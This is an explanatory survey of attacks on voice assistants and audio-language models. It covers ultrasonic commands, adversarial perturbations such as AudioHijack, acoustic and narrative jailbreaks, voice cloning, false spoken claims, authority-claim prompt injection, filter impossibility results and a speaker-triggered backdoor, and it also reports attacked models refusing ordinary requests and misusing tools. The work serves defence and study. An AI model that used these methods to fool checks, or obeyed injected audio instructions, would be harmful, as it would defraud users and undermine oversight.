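The residue at 800 hertz has one eighth of the command's amplitude, and the ultrasound that produced both is gone. A file with 16,000 samples a second couldn't represent that ultrasound. Higher sampling rates help only slightly. *SuperVoice* (2022), a study of ultrasound in human speech, found that the microphone system had filtered out everything above 24,000 hertz. Ling and colleagues used lower carriers, between 17,000 and 22,000 hertz, which a recording could contain. One of their three recording devices, a Redmi phone, preserved the high-frequency trace, but the other two, including an iPhone 14 Pro, removed it.

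The filter doesn't stop the attack because it acts after the squaring. *MetaGuardian* (2025) notes that a filter placed before the amplifier would help, but that modifying commercial microphones or attaching external filters is difficult. Some hardware does better by design, and Zhang and colleagues found that the iPhone 6 Plus resisted the attack well.

### Measuring the residue

Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell injected commands from ordinary recordings, using 15 features of the sound. It classified all 14 test samples correctly, seven of each kind. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a detector that catches only two-thirds of attacks would still catch all seven about one time in 17.

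Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, looked for the residue more systematically. Squaring a sound creates new frequencies at the differences between those already in it. The lowest component of a voice occupies a band about 20 hertz wide, so squaring it puts energy between 0 and 20 hertz, where natural speech has almost none. They first tried measuring the energy below 50 hertz, but fans, air conditioners and wind caused false alarms, and an attacker could keep the residue small by playing the command more softly.

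Roy and colleagues' detector, LipRead, combines three measurements. The first is the energy below 50 hertz, and the second is whether that energy rises and falls with the voice, which the noise of a fan wouldn't do. The third compares the largest positive and negative samples, because the squared voice signal, m(t)², is never negative and tends to push the peaks upwards. An attacker can add low-frequency noise to hide the match with the voice, but this raises the energy below 50 hertz. Roy and colleagues tried 4,000 altered signals to look for ones that could evade the first two measurements, and added the third because some came too close to real speech. They say they have no formal proof that an attack can't get through.

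On recordings that included seven hours of attacks and five hours of human speech, LipRead caught 98 per cent of attacks, with a precision of 97 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged recordings that are attacks, and it is high here partly because so many of the recordings were attacks. If the test clips had the same ratio of attacks to speech as the hours recorded, LipRead wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of the speech clips.

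LipRead's performance depends even more on the microphone. For *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials*, Ning, He and colleagues (2025) rebuilt LipRead and ran 30 rounds on each of nine phones in a quiet laboratory. LipRead succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on five of them, including the iPhone 12 and 13, but less than 63.3 per cent on the iPhone 14 Pro and three others. Ning and colleagues were promoting their own attack, so they had some interest in a poor result for LipRead, but we would expect results to vary between phones because the residue depends on each microphone's electronics. The detector also needs the original low frequencies, which an ordinary phone line cuts off, so an operator who receives the command as a voicemail may have no residue to measure.

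The attacks have improved since 2017, when Zhang and colleagues reached at most 175 centimetres. Ning and colleagues built a device that fits in a bag and succeeded in 76 per cent of attempts, on average, at 8.85 metres. In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) hid a transmitter under a table and sent the command through the tabletop to a phone lying on it. Different frequencies travel through a solid at different speeds, which smears speech, so they trained a model to distort the command beforehand to compensate. Across six phones, the median success rate was above 89.8 per cent for waking the assistant and above 82.8 per cent for getting it to carry out a command. An earlier through-the-table method had a success rate of at most 74 per cent for waking it.

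Liu and colleagues defend against ultrasonic attacks by jamming them instead of inspecting the recording. They argue that detectors often flag an attack only after the assistant has carried out the command, and that switching off the microphone in response also stops the owner from using it. The phone's speaker constantly plays a faint signal at 18,000 hertz. When an attack arrives on a carrier at 21,000 hertz, the squared term in the microphone's response mixes the two and produces a signal at the difference, 3,000 hertz, which is in the middle of the speech band and garbles the command. The defence blocked over 98 per cent of attempts using three kinds of ultrasonic attack, and normal spoken commands still worked.

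This is a strong result, but it protects a phone during recording. It does nothing for an agent that receives a finished file.

### B, C and D through the checks

Suppose the employee's agent uses fairly tolerant limits. The podcast clip B comes from a studio. An internet calling service recorded the cloned voicemail C with no background noise, and the real manager left D over an ordinary phone line from a railway platform. The measurements might look like this:

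| Check | Accepted range | B: perturbed podcast | C: cloned manager | D: real manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 1 to 180 seconds | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Level (decibels, full scale) | −40 to −10 | −20 | −26 | −26 |
| Clipped samples | Under 192 (0.1%) | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| DC offset | −300 to 300 | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| SNR (decibels) | At least 10 | 29 | 40 | 20 |
| Bandwidth (hertz) | At least 3,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 3,400 |
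| Windows with speech | At least 30% | 92% | 88% | 80% |
| Predicted quality (1 to 5) | At least 2.5 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 2.9 |

All three pass. In B, the studio was so quiet that nearly all the measured noise is the adversarial perturbation, which is 29 decibels below the speech. That is an amplitude ratio of 10^(29/20), or about 28, so the perturbation has an RMS of about 116, compared with 3,277 for the speech.

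Many ordinary recordings contain more background noise than that. Zhang and colleagues simulated an office with sound at 55 to 65 decibels, and Roy and colleagues tested their detector with a voice at 65. These figures measure sound pressure in the air, on a scale with a different zero, but subtracting the noise level from the voice level still gives a signal-to-noise ratio. Even with the office at 55 decibels, the voice would be only 10 decibels above the background, so the noise would have about a third of the amplitude of the speech. That is about nine times the relative size of the perturbation in B.

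If the operator raised the minimum SNR to 25 decibels, the agent would refuse the real manager on the platform and still accept both the perturbed podcast and the clone. To reject B by its SNR, the operator would have to set the minimum above 29 decibels, which would also turn away most people calling from an office or a street.

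## Attack recordings that pass the file and signal checks

Recording B passed the noise check because its perturbation was 29 decibels quieter than the speech and the agent required only 10. An attacker who knew that limit could have sized the perturbation to fit it. A harmful recording can pass every check described so far in at least two other ways. An attacker can have the same request spoken in many voices and styles until a model complies. The recording can also be ordinary speech that is false or that comes from someone with no right to make the request, as in voicemail C.

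### Computing a perturbation

The attacker starts with a harmless recording x and chooses a response r for the model to give. The task is to find an altered recording x̂ that makes r as likely as possible while staying close to x. Chen and colleagues write this roughly as follows:

minimise L(M(x̂, c), r), subject to ‖x̂ − x‖ < ε

Here M is the model and c is whatever the user says or types alongside the clip. L is the loss, a number that falls as r becomes more likely. ‖x̂ − x‖ measures the difference between the two recordings, and ε is the largest difference the attacker will accept. An attacker who has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can calculate whether raising or lowering each sample slightly would reduce the loss. Software then shifts all the samples slightly in the directions that reduce the loss and repeats the process many times.

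These tiny changes can have a large combined effect. Suppose, as a simplification, that moving any one sample by 1 shifts the model's score for r by 0.001. A twelve-second clip has 192,000 samples, so moving each by 1 in the direction that raises the score adds 192. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift is about 0.44 (0.001 × √192,000). Both sets of changes have an RMS of 1, so a check on level or noise cannot distinguish them.

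Any format or range rule that the attacker knows becomes a constraint in this calculation. To keep samples between −32,768 and 32,767, the software sets any value outside the range to the nearest limit. The number of samples doesn't change, so neither does the duration, and a minimum signal-to-noise ratio sets the value of ε. If a check returns only pass or fail, the attacker can run it on finished clips and discard the ones that fail. Each constraint leaves fewer recordings to choose from, and a strict enough set might leave none that work. But the limits in an ordinary upload check have to be loose enough to accept real recordings made on cheap phones in noisy places.

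Researchers first developed such attacks against speech recognisers. The earliest, from about 2015, distorted spoken commands until people heard only noise but a recogniser could still pick out the words. In 2018, Carlini and Wagner showed that a small computed change to a recording could make a recogniser produce a transcript of the attacker's choice. By 2019, others were hiding the change at frequencies where louder sounds mask it. Chen and colleagues left this method out of their comparisons because simple filtering can remove the change.

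### AudioHijack

AudioHijack, an attack that Chen and colleagues presented at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, targets audio-language models. The attacker can alter the audio clip but doesn't know what the user will ask the model to do with it.

AudioHijack uses a perturbation to control how the model's reply begins. A language model chooses each token of a reply based on the ones before it, so if the reply begins by agreeing to download a certain file, the model tends to continue as if the user had asked for that. Chen and colleagues considered two simpler approaches. A spoken command mixed into the clip is easy to hear and works only on models that follow spoken instructions. Matching the model's internal representation of the clip to that of a written command is unreliable, because models represent sound and text differently.

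Models that use discrete audio tokens match sound to the nearest entry in a fixed list. Because this choice changes abruptly, an attacker can't directly calculate which way to move each audio sample. Chen and colleagues replaced the choice with a smooth approximation during that calculation. They also couldn't know which instruction a user would give, so they prepared each clip against 100 different instructions. They rewarded changes that increased the model's attention to the clip, meaning the weight it gives that part of the input when it chooses the next token. A detector could also look for this extra attention. On Mistral's Voxtral-Mini, clips prepared for a single pair of instructions caused the intended misbehaviour in 18 to 65 per cent of tests with other instructions. For clips prepared against many instructions, the rate was above 77 per cent.

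The third problem was keeping the change hard to hear. Adding noise tends to produce an electronic hiss, so Chen and colleagues filtered the clip to imitate the echo of a real room. They then rescaled the result to the original's RMS, so a level check gives the same reading before and after the attack.

Chen and colleagues tested 13 models and six kinds of misbehaviour. They altered harmless 15-second clips, called carriers, and tested each one with 100 instructions they had not used in preparing it. Average success rates ranged from 0.79 to 0.96, depending on the misbehaviour. SpeechGPT was the main exception, with rates of 0.15 to 0.42. They attribute this to its list of only 1,000 audio tokens, which gives the attacker less room for fine adjustments. Other models with discrete tokens have more than 16,300.

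In one test that closely resembles the attack in recording B, the clip was meant to make the model look up the user's calendar and email the entries to the attacker. This worked in 95 per cent of trials on Ultravox-v5, 83 per cent on Phi-4-Multimodal and 59 per cent on Voxtral-Mini. Voxtral-Mini often output a request for the user's confirmation before sending the email, so it attempted the tool calls in 63 per cent of trials. Of those calls, 97 per cent had the correct syntax, and 96 per cent of these ran with the right details (0.63 × 0.97 × 0.96 ≈ 0.59).

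At 12 seconds, B is long enough for this kind of attack. On Voxtral-Mini, attacks using 10-second carriers succeeded at least 75 per cent of the time for every misbehaviour, and those using 7.5-second carriers at least 63 per cent. A real podcast would be much longer, with minutes of normal audio around the altered part. Chen and colleagues tested this on Gemma-3n, the smallest model, by trying to make it claim that it could hear nothing. A 15-second altered segment succeeded 97 per cent of the time in a one-minute clip and 58 per cent in a ten-minute clip. Doubling the segment to 30 seconds raised the ten-minute rate to 89 per cent. Preparing each 15-second segment took between half an hour and two hours on two graphics processors.

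The evidence that people wouldn't notice the change is weaker. The average signal-to-noise ratio was above 28 decibels for speech, music and other sounds, but Chen and colleagues measured it against a version of the original with room echo already added. The figure leaves out the echo, which may be the most noticeable part of the change. They used software rather than listeners to judge the clips' quality and intelligibility. Someone who knows how a podcast usually sounds might wonder why one passage seems to come from a different room. A validator can't calculate the signal-to-noise ratio because it doesn't have the reference recording, and many legitimate recordings have more echo than these clips.

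### Attacks on commercial models

Chen and colleagues also sent clips to three commercial models from Microsoft and Mistral. They made the clips using freely available models from the same companies and, for each misbehaviour, selected 50 that had worked on those models. The table shows the share that also worked on the commercial models.

| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft) | Voxtral-Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral-Small (Mistral) |
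|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it cannot hear the audio | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| Refuses an ordinary request | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| States a falsehood | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Passes on a phishing link | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Adopts another persona | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Misuses a tool | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.41 |

These clips had all succeeded once before, so an untested clip would be less likely to work. But a real attacker can also test clips on a local model and send only the ones that work.

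The attacker needs the weights of the target model or a close relative. Chen and colleagues used the public version of Voxtral-Mini to make the clips for both Mistral models. Voxtral-Small processes sound the same way but has a different, larger language model, and the attack succeeded less often on it for every misbehaviour. The lowest success rate was for phishing links, where the model has to reproduce an exact web address. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their clips don't transfer well between unrelated models. An operator whose model has no public relative is therefore safer from this method, though many companies publish their models or close variants.

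In these tests, the commercial models received the clips through an API, an interface that lets one program send data to another. Nobody played the clips near a phone or smart speaker, so the results don't show that AudioHijack would work that way.

### Attacks through the air

A perturbation that works as a file can fail when someone plays it aloud, because the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone all change the sound. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen2-Audio in *Attacker’s Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*. They computed short noises that made the model produce phrases such as "Hey Qwen, send money to X". When they gave the model the noises as files, it produced the exact phrase every time.

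Sadasivan and colleagues then played a four-second noise from a laptop, recorded it on an iPhone 15 and gave the recording to the model. Noises computed without allowing for how sound changes as it travels through the air never worked. The researchers then computed noises to work even after random time shifts and the removal of some frequencies. These succeeded 70 per cent of the time, and adding random background noise during the computation raised this to 100 per cent. Each percentage comes from only ten generated responses. An attack counted as successful if the target words appeared in the model's output, and no live assistant carried out a command. The researchers also note that their tests left out wake-word detection and any password check before a payment.

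They obtained the same 100 per cent for "Hey Qwen" after instructing the model to ignore background noise. Changing the recording's sampling rate by a fifth stopped the attack, as did compressing the recording with a neural network, but the noises had not been computed to survive either step. Random time shifts had also stopped an earlier version, until the researchers included such shifts in the computation. They expect that an attacker who knew about the compression could probably adapt to it too.

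The signal checks might catch some of these noises if they arrived as separate files. Samples in the quietest noises never exceeded 1 per cent of full scale, so their level was at most −40 decibels, the lower limit for the employee's agent. A noise with no real speech in it might also fail the speech check. The noise that worked through the air could reach 10 per cent of full scale. In a live conversation, the microphone would also pick up someone talking, so the combined recording would probably pass both the level check and the speech check.

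An attacker may also want only to stop the system from understanding its user. Sadasivan and colleagues added a computed noise to 2,000 short clips of speech and compared the transcripts with those of the clean clips. They measured the word error rate, which is roughly the number of wrong, missing or extra words divided by the number of words in the clean transcript. It was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for random noise of similar size. In such an attack, the words and voice are genuine and the user is allowed to use the system, but the system acts on the wrong text.

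### One request in many voices

An attack can alter the speech itself instead of adding noise to it. In *SMACK* (2023), Yu, Chang and colleagues changed the prosody of speech, meaning features such as its rhythm and intonation, but kept the words the same. They tested the altered speech on five transcription systems and two speaker-recognition systems, without access to the systems' internal workings, and found that it could mislead both kinds. It also evaded the leading defences of the time, and listeners found it more natural than speech with adversarial noise.

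Researchers have since tried similar variation on audio-language models, mostly to jailbreak them, which means getting them to give help they are supposed to refuse. The attacker in a jailbreak is usually the person talking to the model, whereas in recording B a third party planted an instruction in someone else's audio.

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares several attack methods on ten freely available models. The researchers converted 100 harmful requests to synthetic speech and sent the models only the audio. The success rates below are averages for models with no added guard or defensive instructions.

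| Method | What the attacker changes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Nothing | 0.071 |
| Content dilution | Surrounds the request with harmless tasks | 0.165 |
| Literal attack | Adds orders to ignore rules or not to refuse | 0.176 |
| Signal variation, best of 20 | Speed, pitch, volume, noise, echo or compression | 0.223 |
| Narrative framing | Gives the model a role to play in a story | 0.376 |
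| Acoustic variation, best of 20 | Language, accent, emotion, age, gender or speaking rate | 0.458 |

Feng and colleagues made 20 versions of each request and counted the attack as a success if any of them worked, so their highest rate, 45.8 per cent, isn't directly comparable with the figures for a single attempt. If each version had the plain request's 7.1 per cent chance and the attempts were independent, at least one of the 20 would succeed 77 per cent of the time. The actual rate is lower, probably because a model that refuses one version of a request is likely to refuse others. It is still more than six times the plain request's rate, so changing the delivery and trying repeatedly helps the attacker considerably.

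It is less clear how much of this comes from the sound of the voice. The variations included translation into nine other languages, and only 283 of the 2,000 clips were in English. Some models may be worse at refusing harmful requests in Korean or Portuguese, in which case a typed translation might work too. Successful clips covered many languages, accents and emotions, but Feng and colleagues warn that this doesn't show which feature made any clip succeed.

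The attack success rate also varied widely between models. With 20 acoustic variations, it was 0.66 for Voxtral-Small and 0.12 for MOSS-Audio-4B. But MOSS-Audio-4B also refused 56 of 100 harmless requests, so part of its resistance came from refusing too much. All the speech was synthetic, and the study included no commercial voice assistant.

Signal checks are unlikely to stop this method. Feng and colleagues transcribed their clips with a speech recogniser and remade any with too many errors, so the recordings they used were intelligible. The English clips averaged about six seconds. A rule that rejected strong accents, whispering or elderly voices would mainly reject honest callers. Re-encoding isn't a dependable defence either, because the signal variations included MP3 and Opus compression and changes of sampling rate.

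The attacker needs only a speech synthesiser and the chance to keep trying. Preparing and testing 20 acoustic variations took about 75 seconds per request, compared with 12 seconds for a single narrative. An attacker who can leave only one voicemail, or who can't see how the agent responds, loses much of the advantage of repeated attempts.

### Stories told aloud

In narrative framing, the attacker puts the request in a story and asks the model to play a character who answers it. This attack reached a success rate of 0.376 in a single attempt. The recording is normal speech throughout, and the attacker has no reason to hide anything in the signal.

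In *Now You Hear Me*, Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a persuasive voice makes such stories more effective. They compared 520 harmful requests in nested stories as text and as speech in five styles, including authoritative and friendly. The table gives the success rates for the text and for the most effective style.

| Model | Written story | Best spoken style |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 44.4% | 57.9% |
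| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 86.2% | 88.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 98.9% | 84.6% |

On Gemini 2.0 Flash, the story accounted for nearly all of the attack's success. The voice made more difference on GPT-4o Realtime, although the comparison favours speech because it uses the best of five styles, chosen after the test. Speech was less successful on Qwen2.5-Omni, but this doesn't mean that the model was safer, because Yu and colleagues found that only 13 per cent of its failed responses to speech were real refusals. In the rest, the model stopped too early, repeated itself or did both.

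Yu and colleagues report a much higher rate of 98.26 per cent on Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used software that rewrote each request over up to 30 rounds and kept the most effective speaking style each time. The same procedure with a standard voice reached 89.61 per cent, so the speaking style added less than nine percentage points.

Tone alone had very little effect. Without the story, speaking the requests in an urgent voice raised the success rate on Gemini 2.0 Flash from 4.3 to 5.6 per cent, or about four more requests out of 300. In a test of 20 prompts recorded by people, an authoritative delivery succeeded on one or two more than the written text did. These differences are too small to establish much about human speech. The Gemini and GPT-4o models date from 2024, so newer models may respond differently.

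Overall, the wording seems to matter more than the delivery in these attacks. This helps operators who can examine a transcript, because a story is visible in the text even when nothing in the signal looks unusual.

### False statements in a recording

A recording can also mislead a model that has no reason to refuse the task. In *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, Seth, Kumar and colleagues (2026) took clips of everyday sounds and music and added a synthetic voice that mentioned a sound the clip didn't contain. The voice might say it heard a dog barking, before a clip with no dog in it. They asked the model about the recording and counted the attack as successful if the model answered as though the missing sound were real.

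For Gemini 3 Pro, with missing sounds that would have been plausible in the scene, the results were as follows.

| Recording | Question | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original clip | Is the sound there? | 22.0% |
| Original clip | Takes the sound for granted, such as asking when it occurs | 71.1% |
| Clip with false spoken claim | Describe everything you hear | 38.8% |
| Clip with false spoken claim | Takes the sound for granted | 79.7% |

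The wording of the question has a large effect even without the spoken claim. When the question already assumes that the sound is there, adding the claim raises the success rate by only about nine points. The 38.8 per cent figure may worry an operator more, because the user asks a neutral question and all the false information comes from the recording. It can't be compared directly with the 22.0 per cent above it, because the questions differ.

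Seth and colleagues found the problem in all six models they tested. They also trained Qwen2.5-Omni on examples of correct answers. On questions that assumed a plausible sound was present, its error rate then fell from 79.2 to 40.2 per cent for the original clips, but only from 96.7 to 86.6 per cent for clips with a false spoken claim. Another language model judged the answers and agreed with human judges on 92.4 per cent of a sample of 200.

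If someone in the background of a recording says an alarm went off when none did, an agent that writes incident reports from audio could log the alarm as real. The speaker might simply be mistaken. The recording would pass the signal checks because the speech is clear and at a normal volume, and a check for synthetic voices wouldn't help if the speaker is a real person. An attacker only needs a way to get the statement into the recording, not access to the model.

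### A borrowed voice

Recording C works even though the agent understands the request correctly. To make it, the attacker needs voice-cloning software, some of the manager's speech and enough knowledge of the business to make the invoice believable. The speech could come from recorded meetings, interviews or old voicemails.

In the signal checks, the clone scored better than the real manager on both noise and predicted quality. An attacker worried that the recording sounded too clean could add background noise or send it over a phone line. The request would still work, because the agent only has to understand the words.

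How much the clone helps the attacker depends on the system. An employee who plays the voicemail may recognise the manager's voice and trust it. If an agent works only from a transcript, the clone adds nothing, because a stranger could give the manager's name in any voice.

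## Why no test of the recording alone can settle whether to trust it

The attacks described so far got past particular checks, and a better check would stop some of them. But an agent that examines only the recording will still sometimes lack the information it needs to decide whether to act. Three arguments support this, based on the number of acceptable recordings, the overlap between attacks and harmless recordings, and the context in which a recording arrives. The third is the strongest.

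### Counting the acceptable recordings

Each sample in a 16-bit recording can take one of 65,536 values. If each sample in any of the 12-second voicemails can move up or down by at most 8, it has 17 possible values, unless it is already close to the top or bottom of the range. Each voicemail has 192,000 samples, so this gives 17^192,000 different recordings, a number with about 236,000 digits.

If software picks the changes at random, they have an RMS of about 4.9, roughly 50 decibels below speech with an RMS of 1,638. Nearly all these files would therefore pass the same file and signal checks as the original. The perturbation in recording B is more than 20 times larger, and the agent still accepted the recording.

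Passing a test is therefore almost no evidence of what a recording will do, because that also depends on the program that interprets it. Poll points out that input cannot do damage while an application only passes it around without interpreting it. B's hidden instruction may work on one model and fail on another, even though its header is correct whichever model receives the file.

However, the count doesn't rule out a better test, because a simple rule can divide a huge set. For example, a program can separate recordings by whether their first sample is even or odd. The count also doesn't show that any of these recordings is dangerous, and most would probably produce the same transcript as the original. The evidence of danger comes from experiments such as AudioHijack.

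*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a better reason to doubt claims about detectors. Suppose a detector works against every perturbation up to size ε, so that the model correctly handles any altered recording the detector accepts. Someone could then build a classifier that resists perturbations up to ε/2. Given a recording, the classifier would search everything within ε/2 of it for a version the detector accepts, then use the model's answer for that version. The search always succeeds because the clean original is within range. Any version it finds is at most ε from the original, so the detector's guarantee applies and the model's answer is correct.

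The search would take far too long to be useful, but it shows that a claim about a detector's robustness implies a claim about a classifier's. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best available. Those claims were probably too optimistic, although the result doesn't show that a robust detector is impossible.

### The overlap between attacks and harmless recordings

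A detector works from features such as the noise level or the output of a neural network. Total variation distance measures how well those features could separate attacks from harmless recordings. It is the largest difference, for any set of feature values, between the share of attacks that fall in the set and the share of harmless recordings that do. The distance is 0 if the two groups have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap.

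Here is an invented example with one feature.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Harmless recordings | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 decibels | 20% | 10% |
| 15 to 25 decibels | 30% | 30% |
| 25 to 35 decibels | 30% | 40% |
| Over 35 decibels | 20% | 20% |

The largest difference is ten percentage points, so the distance is 0.1. An operator could achieve this difference by flagging every recording between 25 and 35 decibels, which would catch 40 per cent of attacks but also flag 30 per cent of harmless ones.

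No test of these features can do better. Let F be the set of feature values that a test flags, and let A(F) and H(F) be the shares of attacks and harmless recordings that fall in it. Then:

true positive rate − false positive rate = A(F) − H(F) ≤ TV(A, H)

The inequality holds because the total variation distance, TV(A, H), is the largest difference between the detection rate and the false positive rate that any choice of F can produce. At a distance of 0.1 and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, a test can catch at most 11 per cent of attacks. The company with 10,000 real voicemails and 10 cloned ones would get about 100 false alarms and, at best, catch about one clone.

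The actual result can be much worse than this limit. With the distributions in the table, the best way to keep false positives at 1 per cent is to flag one in 30 of the recordings between 25 and 35 decibels, chosen at random. This catches only 1.3 per cent of attacks.

Schnell (2026) expresses the same limit as a minimum error rate in *Who Wrote This?*. If attacks and harmless recordings are equally common, any test is wrong at least ½(1 − TV) of the time, or 45 per cent when the total variation distance (TV) is 0.1. A better algorithm can bring a detector closer to this minimum but can't recover information that the features don't contain.

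Harmless recordings also differ from one another. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, considers a university that wants to limit the risk of a false accusation for every student, including those whose writing most resembles AI output. If the closest student's writing is at a distance of 0.05 from AI output and the limit is 1 per cent, the detector can catch at most 6 per cent of AI-written work. Similarly, in voicemail, the honest caller who sounds most like a cloned voice may be someone who speaks through a synthesiser, and a detector that protects this caller from false alarms will miss many clones.

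### What the bound allows

Most attacks today leave traces, and the bound is consistent with detectors that find them. LipRead caught 98 per cent of ultrasonic commands and flagged roughly 4 per cent of ordinary speech, which implies a distance of at least about 0.94 between the two. Even a weaker test can make an attacker's task harder, since fewer recordings will pass it.

Detection also becomes easier with more evidence. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that even if two sources are close together, the distance between them approaches 1 exponentially as a detector collects independent samples from the same source. According to Garland, the number of samples needed for reliable detection grows with 1/δ², where δ is the distance for a single sample, so a distance of 0.1 requires on the order of 100 samples. An operator might therefore catch an account that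 sends hundreds of cloned voicemails. But a payment fraud may need only one recording, and the frames within a single recording are not independent samples.

The distance can also change. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), an early application of this bound to detectors of AI writing, estimated that the distance between human and machine text fell as language models improved. Better voice cloning could have the same effect on speech. An adaptive attacker can also reduce the distance, so a good test result shows that the distance is large only for the attacks tested. Garland warns that a poor result doesn't prove the distance is small, because the detector may be bad.

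The bound applies only to the features a test measures. Schnell makes this point by contrasting a detector, which has only a finished essay to examine, with the interrogator in Alan Turing's imitation game, who can keep asking questions. An operator who calls the manager back collects new evidence, and the distance in that evidence may be much larger.

### The same samples from two senders

Recordings C and D produce the same transcript, but a detector that examines the audio samples might still tell them apart, because the cloned voice and the real one differ in sound.

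But suppose the manager sends D, and a stranger later copies the file and resends it to get a second payment. All 192,000 samples are identical, so a test of the samples alone gives the same answer both times and must be wrong about one of them. The total variation distance is zero, and more training data won't increase it. To tell the two apart, the agent needs information from outside the recording, such as proof of the sender's identity or a record that it has already paid the invoice.

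The source of an instruction also determines how much authority it has. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) describes a hierarchy in which system instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank those in third-party content. "Send this to the accounts team" is an order when an employee says it to the agent, but only part of the content when a guest says it on a podcast the agent is summarising.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested a written version of this problem. They generated 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. One version claimed that the assistant was already authorised to act, for example under a company policy, while the other made no such claim. Two of Meta's Prompt Guard classifiers, given only the emails, detected the false claims of authority with areas under the curve of 0.43 and 0.59, where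 guessing gives 0.5. The emails contained none of the usual injection phrases, such as "ignore all instructions", and the classifiers had no information about what the user had actually authorised.

Giving LLaMA-3.3-70B the user's instructions reduced unwanted replies but did not eliminate them. The model sent a reply in over 97 per cent of cases when the user had allowed replies, and in about half when the user had asked only for a summary.

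The surrounding text can also hide an instruction from a classifier. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), the detector ProtectAI-v2 gave an instruction a score of 0.600 inside 600 characters of meaningless padding, but 0.007 inside coherent text of the same length. A coherent podcast transcript might hide an instruction in the same way.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate requests. An attacker can always claim whatever would make the request proper, such as approval from a department head, and an agent that rejects all such claims will also reject true ones. The argument is convincing for an agent that can't verify the claim, but an agent that can ask the department head doesn't have to accept or reject all such claims.

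### Formal limits on filtering

Several researchers have proved limits on filters for language models. The proofs don't deal specifically with audio, and their assumptions restrict what an operator can conclude from them.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, show that for some models, no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. They assume that the filter runs much faster than the model, that there are many possible innocent prompts, and that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a long, fixed sequence of calculations to solve.

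In a standard puzzle, the solver squares a number repeatedly, dividing by a fixed number each time and keeping only the remainder. Squaring 2 ten times this way, with 77 as the divisor, gives 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can skip the repeated squaring, because those factors show that 2^1,024, which is 2 squared ten times, leaves the same remainder as 2^4. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, only the person who chose them can take this shortcut.

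The attacker encrypts a harmful prompt, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. A text generator normally chooses randomly between possible words. The attacker replaces that randomness with the puzzle and the encrypted prompt, and the resulting text reads like any other innocent prompt. The model works out which choices produced the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the harmful prompt and follows it. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution the encrypted prompt looks random.

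The lowest bits of the samples in a 12-second clip could hold 24,000 bytes, which is plenty of room for such a message. But an ordinary model wouldn't decode it. Ball and colleagues had to construct a model that does, and they acknowledge that this model may be contrived. Their result rules out a filter that is guaranteed to work for every model, but doesn't show that any model now in use has this weakness.

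*The Defense Trilemma*, by Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), shows that software that rewrites prompts before they reach a model can't make every output safe if it gives similar prompts similar rewrites and leaves safe prompts unchanged. Because prompts can change gradually from safe to unsafe, such software must also leave some prompt exactly on the boundary unchanged. This could apply to a filter that smooths a recording to remove hidden content. It doesn't apply to a validator that rejects input rather than rewriting it, to checks on the model's output or to human review.

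Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour is acceptable. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that the same limit applies to filters, because a prompt can contain a program. However, they note that the limit doesn't strictly hold for inputs of limited length. There are finitely many 12-second recordings, so a complete list of correct verdicts could exist in principle, although nobody could store it.

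An operator might instead play the recording to a copy of the model and watch what it does. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes conditional instructions that can defeat this test, such as one that tells the agent to send an invoice to the attacker only if the user asks to pay it. If nobody asks for a payment during the test, the instruction does nothing.

### When the recording is harmless and the model is not

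A harmless recording can also lead to an unauthorised action if someone has tampered with the model. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave in response to a trigger, in this case one person's ordinary voice. The attacker needs some public recordings of that person and access to the model during fine-tuning, when a developer trains an existing model further. After that, the attacker doesn't have to supply or alter any audio.

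Krčo and colleagues first trained speech recognisers to distinguish 251 speakers while continuing to transcribe. They then trained the recognisers on a target speaker's speech paired with altered transcripts, and on other people's speech paired with normal ones. In the main experiment, the target was the actor Judi Dench, and they used two minutes of her real speech and 18 minutes from a voice-cloning program.

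When a compromised version of the speech recogniser Whisper transcribed new recordings of one woman, it added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to 93.2 per cent of the transcripts. It did the same for 1.7 per cent of clips of other speakers. The researchers then gave transcripts containing the request to agents based on GPT-4o and three Claude models. The agents, working in a simulated bank, made the transfer in 47.9 to 82.3 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Together, these rates imply that roughly 45 to 77 per cent of the woman's recordings would lead to a transfer.

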